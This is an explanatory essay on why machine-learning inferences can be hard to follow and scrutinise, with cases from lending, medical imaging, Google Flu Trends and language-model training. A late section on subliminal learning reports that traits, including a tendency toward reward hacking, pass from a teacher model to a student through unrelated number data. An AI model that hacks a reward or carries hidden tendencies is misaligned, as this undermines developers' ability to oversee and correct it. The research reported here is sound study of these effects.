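# Transparency and scrutiny of algorithmic systems whose inferences are not intuitive

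## What makes an algorithm's inferences hard to follow?

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure that turns facts into a result. Banks, hospitals, welfare offices and employers use algorithms to decide who gets a loan, which patient a doctor should see first, which benefit claims to investigate and which job applicants to interview. For most of the history of computing, a person wrote the procedure and could say what each line was for. Now computers derive many of these procedures from large collections of past cases, and the large language models behind chatbots were made this way too. The relationships these systems rely on are often too complex for anyone to follow, and some are easy to follow but make no sense to the people who read them.

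People who worry about this usually ask for transparency, which means making information about a system available to the public, the person affected or an examiner. Scrutiny means using that information to examine whether the system works as claimed and whether its grounds for decision are acceptable. The Council of Europe's *Common ethical challenges in AI* treats it as reasonable to expect that, where data serve as evidence for a conclusion, the connection between the two should be intelligible and open to scrutiny. Oversight is scrutiny combined with the power to correct or stop the system. A newspaper can scrutinise a welfare algorithm, but only a court, a regulator or the agency itself can stop it. Resilience is a system's ability to keep working when people game it, attackers probe it or circumstances change. It belongs with the other terms because people who know exactly what a system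 measures can sometimes change the measurement without changing anything else.

### A rule that nobody wrote

Take an invented lender that scores loan applications like this:

score = 40 + 5 × income (in units of €10,000) − 8 × missed payments + 6 if the application comes from a desktop computer

An application needs 50 points to pass. Someone who earns €30,000, has missed one payment and applies from a phone scores 40 + 15 − 8 = 47, so the lender refuses the loan. The same person would have scored 53 when applying from a desktop computer.

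The formula is a model, which is a rule that is learned from data and turns inputs into a score, prediction or answer. Income, missed payments and device type are its features, the recorded facts it takes as input. The numbers 5, −8 and 6 are its weights.

A credit officer could have written a formula of the same shape. She would have chosen the features based on her views about borrowers, and she could have defended the eight points if a customer complained. In training, by contrast, a computer finds the weights from data. Stein and Raidl (2026) describe the usual procedure in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*. The developer collects past cases and labels each with the true outcome, here whether the borrower repaid. The developer also settles the general form of the rule but leaves the weights open. A loss function measures how far the rule's predictions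 fall from the labels, and a learning algorithm changes the weights step by step to reduce the loss. The developer then tests the model on cases kept out of training. If the model does well, it usually goes into use; otherwise, the developer adjusts the settings and trains again.

The formula includes the six points because they made its errors on past loans smaller, and no one needs an opinion about desktop computers at any point.

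A term of that kind is plausible. In *On the Rise of FinTechs*, Berg, Burg and colleagues (2020) studied more than 250,000 observations of the traces people leave simply by visiting a website. They found that these traces predicted default at least as well as credit bureau scores did. The traces worked about as well for customers with no bureau score, for whom a lender would most want them.

### Four complaints about black boxes

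People often call a system a "black box" when they can see its inputs and outputs but not its workings. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, argue that the phrase conflates four separate obstacles: secrecy, the need for expertise, inscrutability and non-intuitiveness. They adapted Jenna Burrell's 2016 list of deliberate secrecy, technical illiteracy, and scale and complexity, and their important addition was non-intuitiveness.

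Secrecy can hide a system's existence or only its workings. Many companies that score consumers sell the scores to other businesses, so the consumers never hear of the scores. Others disclose that a score exists but withhold the method, as a trade secret or to prevent gaming. Selbst and Barocas point out that such secrecy doesn't depend on the technology. A bank manager who turns people down without disclosing his reasons is open to the same objection, and an American government committee insisted as early as 1973 that the existence of a personal records system should never be secret.

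A reader may also lack expertise. Campaigners often demand the source code, the instructions that programmers write, but most people cannot understand it. Users of AI sometimes understand little more. Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags* reported on a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, in which 75% of 118 financial firms used AI and nearly half of those users had only a "partial understanding" of it. The figure does not separate what training could fix from what is hard to understand in the models themselves. The need for expertise is not new, since most people cannot read a tax code or a structural engineer's calculations either.

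The hypothetical lender could easily remove both obstacles by printing its formula on the application form with a sentence of explanation. That would not remove inscrutability or non-intuitiveness. A model is inscrutable when it is too complex for a person to work through, even with full access. It is non-intuitive when it relies on a relationship that people can state but cannot sensibly explain.

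Selbst and Barocas hold that the complexity of its rules and their strangeness to people set machine learning apart, because both come from what makes the technique useful, its ability to pick up subtle relationships that people overlook. The difference is one of degree, as they partly concede, since bureaucracies produced byzantine rules long before computers did and people have always objected to decisions made on odd grounds. But a learned rule can have a million terms, far more than any clerk has put in one.

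### When complexity defeats the reader

Selbst and Barocas break complexity down into four mathematical properties, only one of which concerns size.

A model is linear in a feature when the output changes at a constant rate as that feature changes. In the loan formula, another €10,000 of income adds five points whether the applicant is poor or rich, so a reader who has seen two cases can work out the rest. Suppose the lender instead doubled the penalty with each missed payment, from 8 points for one to 16 for two and 32 for three. That rule is not linear, and although it still fits in one sentence, few people would guess that six missed payments carry a penalty of 256 points.

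A relationship is monotonic when the output only ever moves in one direction as the input rises. More income never hurts an applicant to the invented lender. Real scorecards have been less orderly. In 1980 the legal scholar Winnie Taylor described one that gave points for time at the current address, and Selbst and Barocas reproduce some of its values:

| Time at current address | Points |
|---|---|
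| Less than 6 months | 39 |
| 6 months to 1 year 5 months | 30 |
| 1½ years to 3 years 5 months | 27 |
| 7½ years | 39 again |

Someone who had just moved in did better than someone who had lived in the same place for three years. An applicant who knew the first two rows would have been wrong about the last.

The same scorecard lacks continuity, meaning that a small change in input can cause a large change in output. An applicant lost nine points on reaching six months at an address. The invented lender's score rises smoothly with income, but its decision changes abruptly at the pass mark. An applicant with one missed payment and a phone gets the loan with an income of €36,000 but not with €35,900.

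Dimensionality is the number of variables. A score based on one feature can be drawn as a line, and a score based on two can be drawn as a surface, but the loan formula has three features and cannot be drawn in full. It is still manageable because its terms add up separately, so a missed payment lowers the score by eight points whatever the income. If a missed payment lowered the score by eight points for incomes below €50,000 and by two points for incomes above it, a reader would have to consider income and payment history together. Three features form three pairs that could interact this way, and a hundred features form 4,950, not counting combinations of three.

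All four properties affect simulatability, which is a person's ability to work through a model in their head. In the standard account, from Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), a person who fully understands a model should be able to take its inputs and weights and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction. Lipton admits that "reasonable" is subjective, but human patience and memory are limited enough that estimates of it should differ by only a few orders of magnitude. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a comparison of models meant to be readable, still uses this test. It counts a model as simulatable if a person can inspect all of it at once and calculate its output, so it limits the depth of the decision trees it compares.

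A decision tree puts each case through a chain of yes-or-no questions, and Lipton noticed an ambiguity in what it means to follow one. A tree that asks 20 questions on every path has over a million endings. A clerk could trace one applicant's 20 questions in a minute or two without knowing what the tree does as a whole. Selbst and Barocas similarly distinguish complete simulation, in which a person can work out the right output for any inputs, from partial simulation, in which the person knows only how certain inputs change the output. Applicants mostly want to know how the tree reached a single decision, but an examiner judging whether the rule is acceptable needs to know much more.

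No type of model is inherently easy to follow. Lipton argues that a linear formula with enough terms, an unwieldy list of rules or a deep decision tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. A neural network is a model made of many small units, each of which adds up weighted inputs and passes the result through a simple function to other units. Large language models are neural networks that are far too large for anyone to work through by hand.

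A person could simulate a model, carrying out every multiplication correctly, without knowing what any of the numbers stood for. Many people would want to know that before saying they understood the model. Lipton treats this as a separate requirement called decomposability, which means that each input, weight and calculation should have its own intuitive explanation. Image-recognition networks often fail it, since training can produce internal features that people have no word for. Selbst and Barocas mostly set this difficulty aside because credit models and similar systems generally use features that experts chose by hand. That was a fair description of credit models in 2018, but it does not apply to language models.

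### A readable rule that makes no sense

The loan formula passes all of these tests. A teenager could apply it by hand and tell the refused applicant exactly what happened, but not why a desktop computer should be worth six points, as much as €12,000 of extra income or three quarters of a missed payment.

Selbst and Barocas distinguish "nonintuitive" from two similar terms. A counterintuitive result is the opposite of what people expect, and an unintuitive one surprises them but becomes clear after an explanation. A nonintuitive relationship gives people no basis for an intuition about it. They use an example from the legal scholar Paul Ohm, who imagined marketers choosing which shoes to advertise to people based on the fruit they eat at breakfast. People could fully understand such a rule without knowing the reason for it.

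Income is already in the formula, so the six points for the desktop term must reflect something beyond the income the applicant declared, and not just that people with desktop computers earn more. Perhaps desktop users have savings, or steadier jobs, or fill in forms more carefully. These explanations are all plausible, and the formula gives no reason to prefer one over the others. Even the size of a weight depends on which other features the developer included. In Lipton's example, a model may associate vaccination with higher or lower flu risk depending on whether it also has features for old age, infancy and weak immunity, since the people most at risk are often the ones who get vaccinated. Similarly, the desktop term might shrink or change sign if the lender added the applicant's age.

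Many critics blame correlation and say that decisions should rest on causes. Selbst and Barocas think this misdescribes the complaint. People readily accept correlations that fit a familiar causal story, even though the story may be false. Real causes can also be as unintuitive as anything in a model. Whether a person does something on a given day depends on mood, sleep, food and many other things, so an accurate causal account of it would hardly be intuitive.

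An intuitive explanation can also make a bad rule seem acceptable. Kroll (2018), in *The fallacy of inscrutability*, imagines a credit model that relies on the quality of a borrower's clothes. It is easy to see why this might predict repayment, since good clothes go with a good income. But wearing them does not make anyone creditworthy, and a borrower can hire a suit, so Kroll would have the lender reject the model during validation, the checks it makes before use. The desktop term is a harder case. Kroll's preference for robust, ideally causal, mechanisms counts against it. Selbst and Barocas would hesitate to reject it, because intuition is good at recognizing plainly acceptable and plainly unacceptable rules but poor at judging ones that are merely strange, and much of the value of machine learning is in finding true patterns that no one would have imagined.

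Of the two problems, inscrutability has to be solved first, because nobody can ask whether a rule makes sense until they know what the rule is. Solving it may only let the lender see the desktop term, without showing whether that term makes sense.

### Watching the training does not settle it

If the reasons for a model's inferences aren't apparent from the finished model, one might expect to find them in its development, because the developer has the data, the learning algorithm and a record of every step.

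This partly works for a formula as simple as the invented lender's. Lipton notes that training a linear model can be proved to reach a single solution, so the same loans will always yield the same weights. Explaining why those loans contain a desktop pattern then requires learning about the borrowers. Neural networks have no such guarantee, and Stein and Raidl argue that full access to a network's training does not make that training understandable. They distinguish prediction opacity, ignorance of what real-world patterns a model has encoded, from learning opacity, a lack of understanding of how the weights evolved during training. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, trace several versions of this distinction through recent philosophy, including Florian Boge's separation of how a network learns from what it learns.

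Stein and Raidl's argument starts from the rule that most training uses. At every step the algorithm changes each weight as follows:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope of the loss with respect to that weight

The slope shows which direction would increase the error, the minus sign moves the weight the other way, and the learning rate sets how far it moves. This rule is simple, but the slope for one weight depends on the current values of potentially all the others, so changing one weight can alter how all the others change next. Stein and Raidl compare this feedback to that between predators and prey, where the size of each population constrains the other. They suggest that this feedback may be why researchers have found no tractable theory of how the weights of a realistic network evolve, and have had to learn about training by running experiments and generalising from the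 results.

Starting points also matter, because even a very short rule can turn almost identical starting values into quite different results. Stein and Raidl use an equation from population biology in which each new value is 4 × x × (1 − x). After ten rounds, a starting value of 0.51 gives about 0.530, while 0.52 gives about 0.996. The counterpart in neural networks is the method developers use to draw the initial weights at random. In experiments from 2010 that Stein and Raidl cite, changing this method changed the error on test cases by up to 12%. In others from 2015, the same network learned its task under one method and failed to learn it under another. The methods differed only in the parameters of the distribution from which the weights were drawn. Stein and Raidl acknowledge that whether this counts as a small change is a matter of judgement.

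Training data can also make a model's inferences hard to follow. In work by Koh and Liang in 2017, altering a single training image too slightly for the eye to detect caused the resulting model to reverse its predictions on 16 of 30 test images. The alteration was adversarial, so the result shows how sensitive training can be, not how sensitive it usually is. Still, a person comparing the two sets of training images would have seen no sign that they would produce different models.

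Stein and Raidl conclude that some opacity may be irreducible, because feedback and sensitivity to data are essential to how networks learn. They establish more firmly that developers who know everything about the set-up often cannot predict, even roughly, what a change to it will do until they try it.

*Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how OpenAI traced an unintended habit in its language models. After launching GPT-5.1 in November 2025, OpenAI staff found that mentions of goblins in ChatGPT's answers had risen by 175%, which did not seem alarming at the time. Some months later, goblins were even more frequent with GPT-5.4, and the company investigated further. The "Nerdy" personality, an optional style that users could select, accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, nearly 80 times as many per response as everywhere else. The staff traced this to a reward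 signal, a score used in training to reinforce some outputs over others. The signal was meant to encourage a nerdy style, but it favoured answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets they audited. The habit had also spread to answers outside the Nerdy style, probably because some of the model's own outputs were used in later training. By the time OpenAI found the cause, it had already begun training GPT-5.5, which also picked up the habit.

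OpenAI owned the whole system and had full access to its training, yet it did not anticipate the habit. It did eventually explain the habit, but doing so took months.

### Is anything wholly inscrutable?

Kroll argues that no deployed system is wholly inscrutable, and that calling a system inscrutable is a category error because it treats a tool as if no one had made it or chosen to use it. Somebody decided that the system was fit for a purpose. That person had, or should have had, reasons for the decision, and other people can examine those reasons even if they cannot follow the system's calculations.

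He describes two ways to understand a system. One is to examine its design: what the makers wanted it to do, which alternatives they considered, why they rejected them and how they know that the result meets the requirements. The other is to measure its inputs, outputs and outcomes. ProPublica journalists did this with COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use in bail decisions. By comparing scores with what later happened, they found that it wrongly rated black arrestees as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Similarly, an advertising company may be unable to say why a certain person saw a certain advertisement, but it knows that its system makes money because it measures that.

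Kroll reasons that if understanding is available by these routes, continued opacity is a choice that reflects the power a system's controllers have over the people it affects. He does not deny that learned models are hard to understand mechanically, but he argues that a firm commits malpractice when it applies a learning algorithm to data without asking what the result ought to capture, and that it should not be allowed to use complexity as an excuse. Aircraft are complex too, and their makers give robust guarantees of safety. He also thinks information is not enough, because authorities can have all the data they need for a judgement and still fail to act, which leaves the system opaque in practice.

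Kroll's argument is a useful corrective to the habit of treating black boxes as unavoidable. It conflicts less with Selbst and Barocas than his article's title suggests, because they are discussing the rule while he is discussing the institution that runs it. For rules that intuition cannot judge, they propose documenting how the developers built the model, which is close to his approach through design. But knowing that a system is "fit for purpose" can leave much unexplained. The invented lender may have faultless records of how it tested the formula and how well the score predicts default, and still have nothing in them that gives the refused applicant a reason for the six points. The goblin case suggests that testing can also miss problems, since GPT-5.1 had passed whatever checks OpenAI made before the launch.

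Philosophers of science have argued more carefully for trusting methods without understanding them. Doboszewski and Elder examine the use of machine learning to reconstruct images of black holes from sparse radio data. They conclude that astronomers can establish that a method is reliable without being able to follow its workings, provided that other methods independently check its results. People trusted microscopes on a similar basis. Doboszewski and Elder would not rely on the opaque method where no such check exists.

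Lending meets that condition only in part. Repayment is an independent check on the score, but the lender sees it only for people who got a loan. The applicant with 47 points did not get one, so the lender will never know whether she would have repaid it.

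## Why do models find relationships that nobody expected?

The desktop term entered the invented lender's formula because it reduced errors on past loans, and training accepts any pattern that does so. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, writes the standard procedure as a search for the rule f that makes this average as small as possible:

average loss = (1/n) × Σ loss(f(x), y)

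Here n is the number of past cases, x stands for the features of one case, y for its true outcome and f(x) for the prediction. The expression does not include why x and y are related. If a feature that causes default and a feature that is only correlated with it reduce the loss by the same amount, nothing in the procedure favors the cause.

The developer also decides which rules the search may consider, and Liang sees this as the main difference between machine learning and economics. An economist studying how people value lotteries might consider only rules in which people maximise their expected utility, with one unknown number for their aversion to risk. The search might then find a surprising value for that number, but it can't find a new kind of rule. A neural network allows far more rules, because even one with a single layer of units between input and output can approximate any continuous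 function if the layer is large enough.

The searches can also be enormous. Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier, in *With Big Data, we are creating artificial intelligences* (2013), report that Google tested 450 million mathematical models to find the handful of search terms that best tracked flu. An epidemiologist working from a theory would have tried a few dozen and known beforehand what each was supposed to mean.

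### Modelling to predict and modelling to explain

Leo Breiman, a statistician who helped invent several of these methods, defended this way of working in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001). He pictured nature as a box that turns inputs into outcomes. Members of the first culture, in which he placed 98% of statisticians, assume a mechanism inside the box, such as a linear formula plus random noise. They estimate its parameters from data and use them to draw conclusions about nature. Members of the second culture treat the inside of the box as unknown. They look for any function that predicts the outcomes and judge it by its accuracy on new cases.

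Breiman objected that conclusions drawn in the first way are about the assumed mechanism, and can be quite wrong if nature works differently. He thought a model that predicted well was a better source of information about the world than a readable one that predicted badly. This is a serious argument, and the success of machine learning since 2001 has made it look stronger. But it applies most directly when the user wants a forecast. In Liang's example, a government wants to change the outcome, so a model that identifies what causes economic development is worth more to it than one that only predicts which countries will escape poverty.

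### Causes, proxies, confounding and shortcuts

A feature can predict an outcome for several reasons. Income is plausibly a direct cause of repayment, since borrowers pay their instalments out of it. Device type is more likely a proxy, a feature that stands in for something missing from the model's data, such as savings.

Confounding occurs when a third factor affects both the feature and the outcome. Suppose that older people own more desktop computers and also default less. Age would then link devices to repayment even if neither affected the other. A confounded feature often works as a proxy for the third factor, so the two terms overlap, but "proxy" describes the feature's role in the model rather than how the link arises.

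A shortcut is a pattern that predicts well in the training data for reasons unrelated to the task. Suppose the lender's collections department retyped every defaulter's file in capital letters. A model trained on those files could identify defaulters almost perfectly from the capitals, but it would be useless for new applicants, whose files nobody has retyped. *SHORTKIT-ML* (2026), which presents a toolkit for detecting shortcuts, cites medical models that used chest drains as a sign of a collapsed lung. Doctors insert a drain to treat the condition, so such a model does best on patients who have already been diagnosed.

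Shortcuts are easy to recognise in examples like these because a story readily comes to mind. Selbst and Barocas discuss a network that distinguished wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the background of the photograph. While writing about it, they found that they disagreed over which animal had been in the snow. They infer that the opposite error would have seemed just as sensible to them.

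### What a held-out test can detect

Some unexpected relationships are coincidences. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, a 2026 commentary on AI in medicine, points out that a network can find associations even in a dataset of random numbers. A good defence is to test the model on cases kept out of training, because a coincidence in one set of cases will rarely recur in another.

The same defence does little against shortcuts or confounding. Liang describes the error on held-out cases as an estimate of how the model will do on new data from the same distribution, meaning cases that arise in the same way as the training cases. The lender's held-out files came from the same cabinet as its training files, and the collections department had retyped the defaulters' files in both sets. A model that relied on the capitals would pass, as would one that relied on income or on device type as a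 proxy for savings, and the lender could not tell from the test score which of these a model had used.

The pneumonia model described by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), is the standard example. In the mid-1990s, researchers in a large American project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the patients at high risk and treat the rest at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler weighted formula. (The AUC, or area under the curve, is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above a randomly chosen patient who survived. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.)

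One of the project's other methods produced readable rules, including one that said a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors believed the opposite, but the pattern was in the data because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the same pattern. They could have corrected that one, but they could not read the networks to find out what else needed correcting, so they did not use the networks on patients.

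Hypothetical figures show why the test data did not reveal the problem. Suppose that 20% of asthmatic patients would die if treated at home and 6% die in intensive care, while 11% of other patients die. The records contain only the 6% and the 11%. The held-out patients went to the same hospitals and got the same care, so asthmatics appear to be at low risk in the test data too. If the developer makes the model safe by raising the asthma weight, as any doctor would want, its measured performance will drop because its predictions for asthmatics will be less accurate on the test set. More records of the same kind could not have supplied the missing 20%, since hospitals did not send asthmatics home.

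Caruana and colleagues later built a readable model using data from 14,199 of the project's patients, 10.86% of whom had died. They trained it on 9,847 patients and tested it on the other 4,352, describing each by 46 features. The asthma pattern appeared again. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed protective, and the researchers suspected that these patients, too, had received early and aggressive treatment. The model also predicted lower risk for patients with no recorded result for blood urea nitrogen, a common laboratory test. Doctors tend not to order the test for people who look healthy, so a missing result apparently reflected a doctor's impression that the patient was well.

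Whether such a model is wrong depends on its use. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, a 2022 talk, Caruana called the pneumonia model correct for health insurers, who want to know what will happen to patients under their usual care. He said it needed repair before anyone used it to decide on treatment. The relationship between asthma and survival was real, and it would last as long as hospitals kept rushing asthmatics into intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit would have ended that practice and so removed the relationship.

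Doctors caught the error because they already knew that asthma makes breathing harder. Selbst and Barocas ask what would have happened if the model had instead linked skin cancer to a lower risk from pneumonia. A doctor couldn't have explained that link, but would have had no good reason to dismiss it either.

### What networks find in X-rays

Images give a network many more places to find patterns than 46 features do, and people cannot list in advance everything an image contains. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. The AUC was 0.91–0.99 for X-rays, 0.87–0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms. Radiologists do not see race in such images and had not expected that a model could detect it.

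The researchers then tested whether the networks were relying on confounders, such as body size or diseases that are more common in some groups. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and disease distribution and breast density each had an AUC of 0.61. The networks still did well after the researchers had filtered the images so heavily that people could no longer tell they were X-rays. The networks also did well on images from hospitals outside the training data, where models that rely on shortcuts usually fail.

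The relationship between medical images and patients' race was real and fairly stable, but nobody could say what it consisted of. Predicting race this way has little direct use, because hospitals can ask patients their race. The danger is that models built for other purposes can pick up the same relationship. If doctors have missed a disease more often in black patients, a network trained on their diagnoses can reproduce the disparity even if race is not one of its features. In 2026, *SHORTKIT-ML* still lists such recoverable traits among the documented problems of medical imaging.

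Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling of Dartmouth Health, a hospital system in New Hampshire, wanted to know how absurd a task they could set a network before it failed. Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer* reports that they took more than 25,000 knee X-rays from a national osteoarthritis study and trained networks to predict whether each patient ate refried beans or drank beer. Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* gives the AUCs as 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer. Both scores are modest but better than chance, though the researchers did not think that knees themselves reveal anything about diet.

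Separate work on the same problem, *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis* (Koback, Hill and colleagues, 2024), found that a network could identify which clinical centre had taken an X-ray more than 95% of the time. This suggests one way a network could predict diet from an X-ray. Eating habits differ by region, so identifying the centre lets it predict diet somewhat better than chance. Physical differences may also help, since men on average drink more beer than women and have larger knees. The team tried to remove the differences between sites and between machines, but Dartmouth Health reports that this barely helped because the networks learned other hidden patterns instead. Hill said that a network could even learn to predict the year an X-ray was taken.

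The relationship between the images and the diets was therefore real in these data, but it was of no use to a doctor. To the extent that it depended on the centres, it would disappear at a hospital that had not taken part. The result is worrying because the same networks, trained on the same images to predict something plausible such as the progress of arthritis, could make their predictions in the same way without arousing suspicion.

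*Promises and limitations of deep learning for predicting knee osteoarthritis progression*, a 2026 review, found that only nine of the studies it covered (27%) had tested their models on independent data. Those models consistently did worse on independent data than on data from their own source. Five other studies claimed an external test but had used a site from the same osteoarthritis project, with the same imaging protocols and the same kind of patients. The review shows that the usual accuracy figures are too optimistic, but it does not prove that the models relied on shortcuts, because accuracy can also fall for other reasons, such as real differences between patients.

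Researchers sometimes look for shortcuts by covering part of the image. A network that can still diagnose a lung disease with the lungs hidden must be using something else in the image. *Mask of Truth* (2025) reports strong evidence from such tests that networks use shortcuts on chest X-rays. For glaucoma, an eye disease, accuracy under masking gave no sign of a shortcut, but the researchers caution that a network can look at the correct region and still use the wrong feature of it. Hospital staff can check for shortcuts they have words for, such as drains and labels. But what a network uses often does not correspond to any concept that people have, and Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, gives this as a general reason why scientists have trouble anticipating shortcuts.

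### Devices, email addresses and loans

Berg, Burg and colleagues studied the traces that customers leave on a website, and found a counterpart to the invented lender's six points for a desktop. Their data covered purchases from late 2015 to the end of 2016 at a German online shop that let customers pay after delivery. Customers who ordered from a mobile phone failed to pay 2.14% of the time, compared with 0.74% for desktop users. Android users defaulted more often than iPhone users, and people who mistyped their email address defaulted much more often than average.

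Together, the traces gave an AUC of 69.6% (where guessing gives 50%), slightly above the credit bureau score's 68.3%. Combining the traces with the score raised the AUC to 73.6%, so the traces must have contained information that the bureau lacked. Some of it is easy to interpret. Owning an iPhone is a fairly good indicator of a high income, and the shop did not know its customers' incomes. A mistyped address may be a proxy for carelessness, though that is the kind of guess Selbst and Barocas warn about.

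These relationships were real and plainly useful to the shop, but it is much less certain that they are stable. Buying furniture on a phone was less common in 2016 than it is now, and the customers who do it today are probably not the same sort of people. Berg and colleagues also recognised that customers might behave differently if they knew what the shop was recording. Customers could easily type more carefully, but they would find it harder to get an iPhone and the income that goes with it.

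### A correlation that stopped holding

Google Flu Trends shows how a relationship of this type can fail. Google launched the service in 2008 to estimate flu cases in the United States from Google searches. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) took a week or two to publish official figures compiled from doctors' reports. Google's estimates were available almost immediately and at first matched those figures closely. When Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier wrote about the 450 million models in 2013, they used the case to illustrate how far such analysis exceeds human understanding and did not question whether it worked.

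Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues reported in *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014) that in early 2013 Google Flu Trends was predicting more than twice the proportion of doctor visits for flu-like illness that the CDC recorded. Its estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. Google stopped publishing them in 2015.

Lazer and colleagues gave two main explanations for the errors of Google Flu Trends. The first was that Google had searched through 50 million terms to fit only 1,152 data points, so many terms were bound to match the flu season by coincidence or because they shared its timing. Searches about high-school basketball, for example, also rise in winter. The developers removed that term by hand, but the service still partly detected winter rather than flu, and it missed the swine flu outbreak in the spring and summer of 2009. The second was that Google kept changing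 its search engine. When it began to suggest related health terms, people searched for them more often even though they were no sicker.

The relationship between searches and flu was real, because ill people look up their symptoms, and it was useful for a while. But it depended on people's habits and on the design of a website that the company relying on the relationship was changing.

### Lists of numbers that carry a preference

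Language models have since provided a case in which inspecting the training data would not reveal the relationship. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) made a language model, the teacher, favour owls. They had it continue lists of random numbers and trained a copy of the original model, the student, on the results, which contained no reference to owls. The student then named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%.

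In their version of the experiment, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026, *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*) instruct the teacher model to love an animal and think about it all the time. They ask it to extend sequences such as "378, 232, 489, 550", and discard answers containing anything except three-digit numbers and separators. They train the student model on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without the instruction, and then ask it 50 questions about its preferences, 100 times each.

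The student is trained only to reproduce the teacher's numbers. But the teacher's instruction to love an animal slightly changes which numbers it produces, and when the student is a copy of the same model, learning to reproduce those numbers also changes its answers to other questions. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) traced this inside two models in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. The instruction shifts the teacher's internal activity in roughly one direction, and training on the numbers shifts the student's activity in nearly the same direction. Reversing that shift in the student removed more than half of the acquired preference.

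The teacher's internal state is a common cause of its numbers and its animal preferences. The signal may be present at only a few positions in the data. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises earlier work in which researchers located the rare positions where teachers with different preferences would have chosen different numbers. Leaving those positions out of training removed most of the effect.

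*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested whether the order of the numbers matters. The researchers recorded how often a teacher started its answers with each number, then built lists by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. These lists produced 40–92% of the original effect in the small Pythia models and 5–36% in OLMo, another family of models. A preference for an animal can therefore be partly encoded in how often a model writes particular numbers.

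A teacher model can pass on skills and tendencies, as well as tastes, through unrelated data. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8% after training on unrelated data from a teacher that could count them. In another experiment, students trained only on numbers from a teacher that tended to hack tried to hack in 58.3% of a game's episodes.

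Researchers disagree about how stable the effect is. Nief and colleagues found it fragile. One of their student models named the wolf in 50.4% of its answers, up from 8.9% before training, but in only 19.9% when the opening instruction called the model ChatGPT instead of its actual name, Qwen. The effect also disappeared when they updated all of the model's weights instead of a small added set. Tang and colleagues did find the effect after a full update, though in a much smaller model. Contrary to the first reports, they also found it between different models, but it was usually tiny. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference than any student in the comparison group, and the median increase among them was 35.3 percentage points. When teacher and student were Pythia models with different starting weights and differently ordered training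 data, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points.

The relationship is real, and it is strong under particular conditions. It doesn't help a developer who wants a student model that is good with numbers, and the obvious precaution of reading the training data and removing anything objectionable doesn't work against it.

### Would causal models solve the problem?

Selbst and Barocas argue that true causes can be as strange as any correlation, so basing decisions on causes would not guarantee rules that people can make sense of. They think a causal model's one advantage would be more reliable predictions, and they doubt that this would satisfy critics who already reject accurate prediction as a justification.

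They are right about intuition, but they undervalue reliability. Google Flu Trends failed because a relationship changed, and the pneumonia model would have failed for the same reason. Causal relationships should be more stable. A drug that kills a bacterium should still kill it after the hospital replaces its scanners or the search engine changes its suggestions, but a correlation that depends on the scanners or the suggestions will not last. Liang makes a related argument that an economic model that predicts imperfectly in many settings can be more useful than one that is very accurate in a single setting.

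The evidence from practice is less favourable. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?*, compared models on 16 prediction tasks in areas such as health, employment and education. Some models used only features that plausibly cause the outcome, and others used every available feature. As expected, the models with all the features were more accurate in the setting where they had been trained, but they were also more accurate in new settings. The researchers chose the causal features by judgement and certainly missed some causes, so the theory may still be correct in the rare case where someone knows all of them.

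A rule that models may rely only on causes would also forbid many sensible inferences. Fever does not cause flu, but doctors are right to take it as a sign of flu. Searches for flu symptoms are likewise an effect of the illness, and Lazer and colleagues found that Google's estimates based on them were still valuable when combined with the CDC's slightly older figures. The service needed regular correction against an independent count.

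The rule would not have caught the asthma pattern either. Under the hospitals' existing practice, asthma did lower the risk of death because it led to intensive care, so a researcher who asked whether asthma affected survival could have correctly answered that it improved survival. The hospital needed to know what would happen to a patient if it sent her home, which is a different causal question. Answering it takes either an experiment, which would usually be unethical here, or medical knowledge from outside the data. Even a readable model does not provide the answer, and Caruana and colleagues warn against interpreting their own model causally.

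How much causes matter depends on how someone intends to use the prediction. Selbst and Barocas discuss a finding that employees who had installed a different web browser from the one supplied with their computer stayed longer in their jobs. An executive at the company that found this suggested that such people make informed choices. An employer could use the pattern to forecast who will leave without knowing whether that explanation is right. But installing the browser on every computer would help keep staff only if the browser itself caused people to stay.

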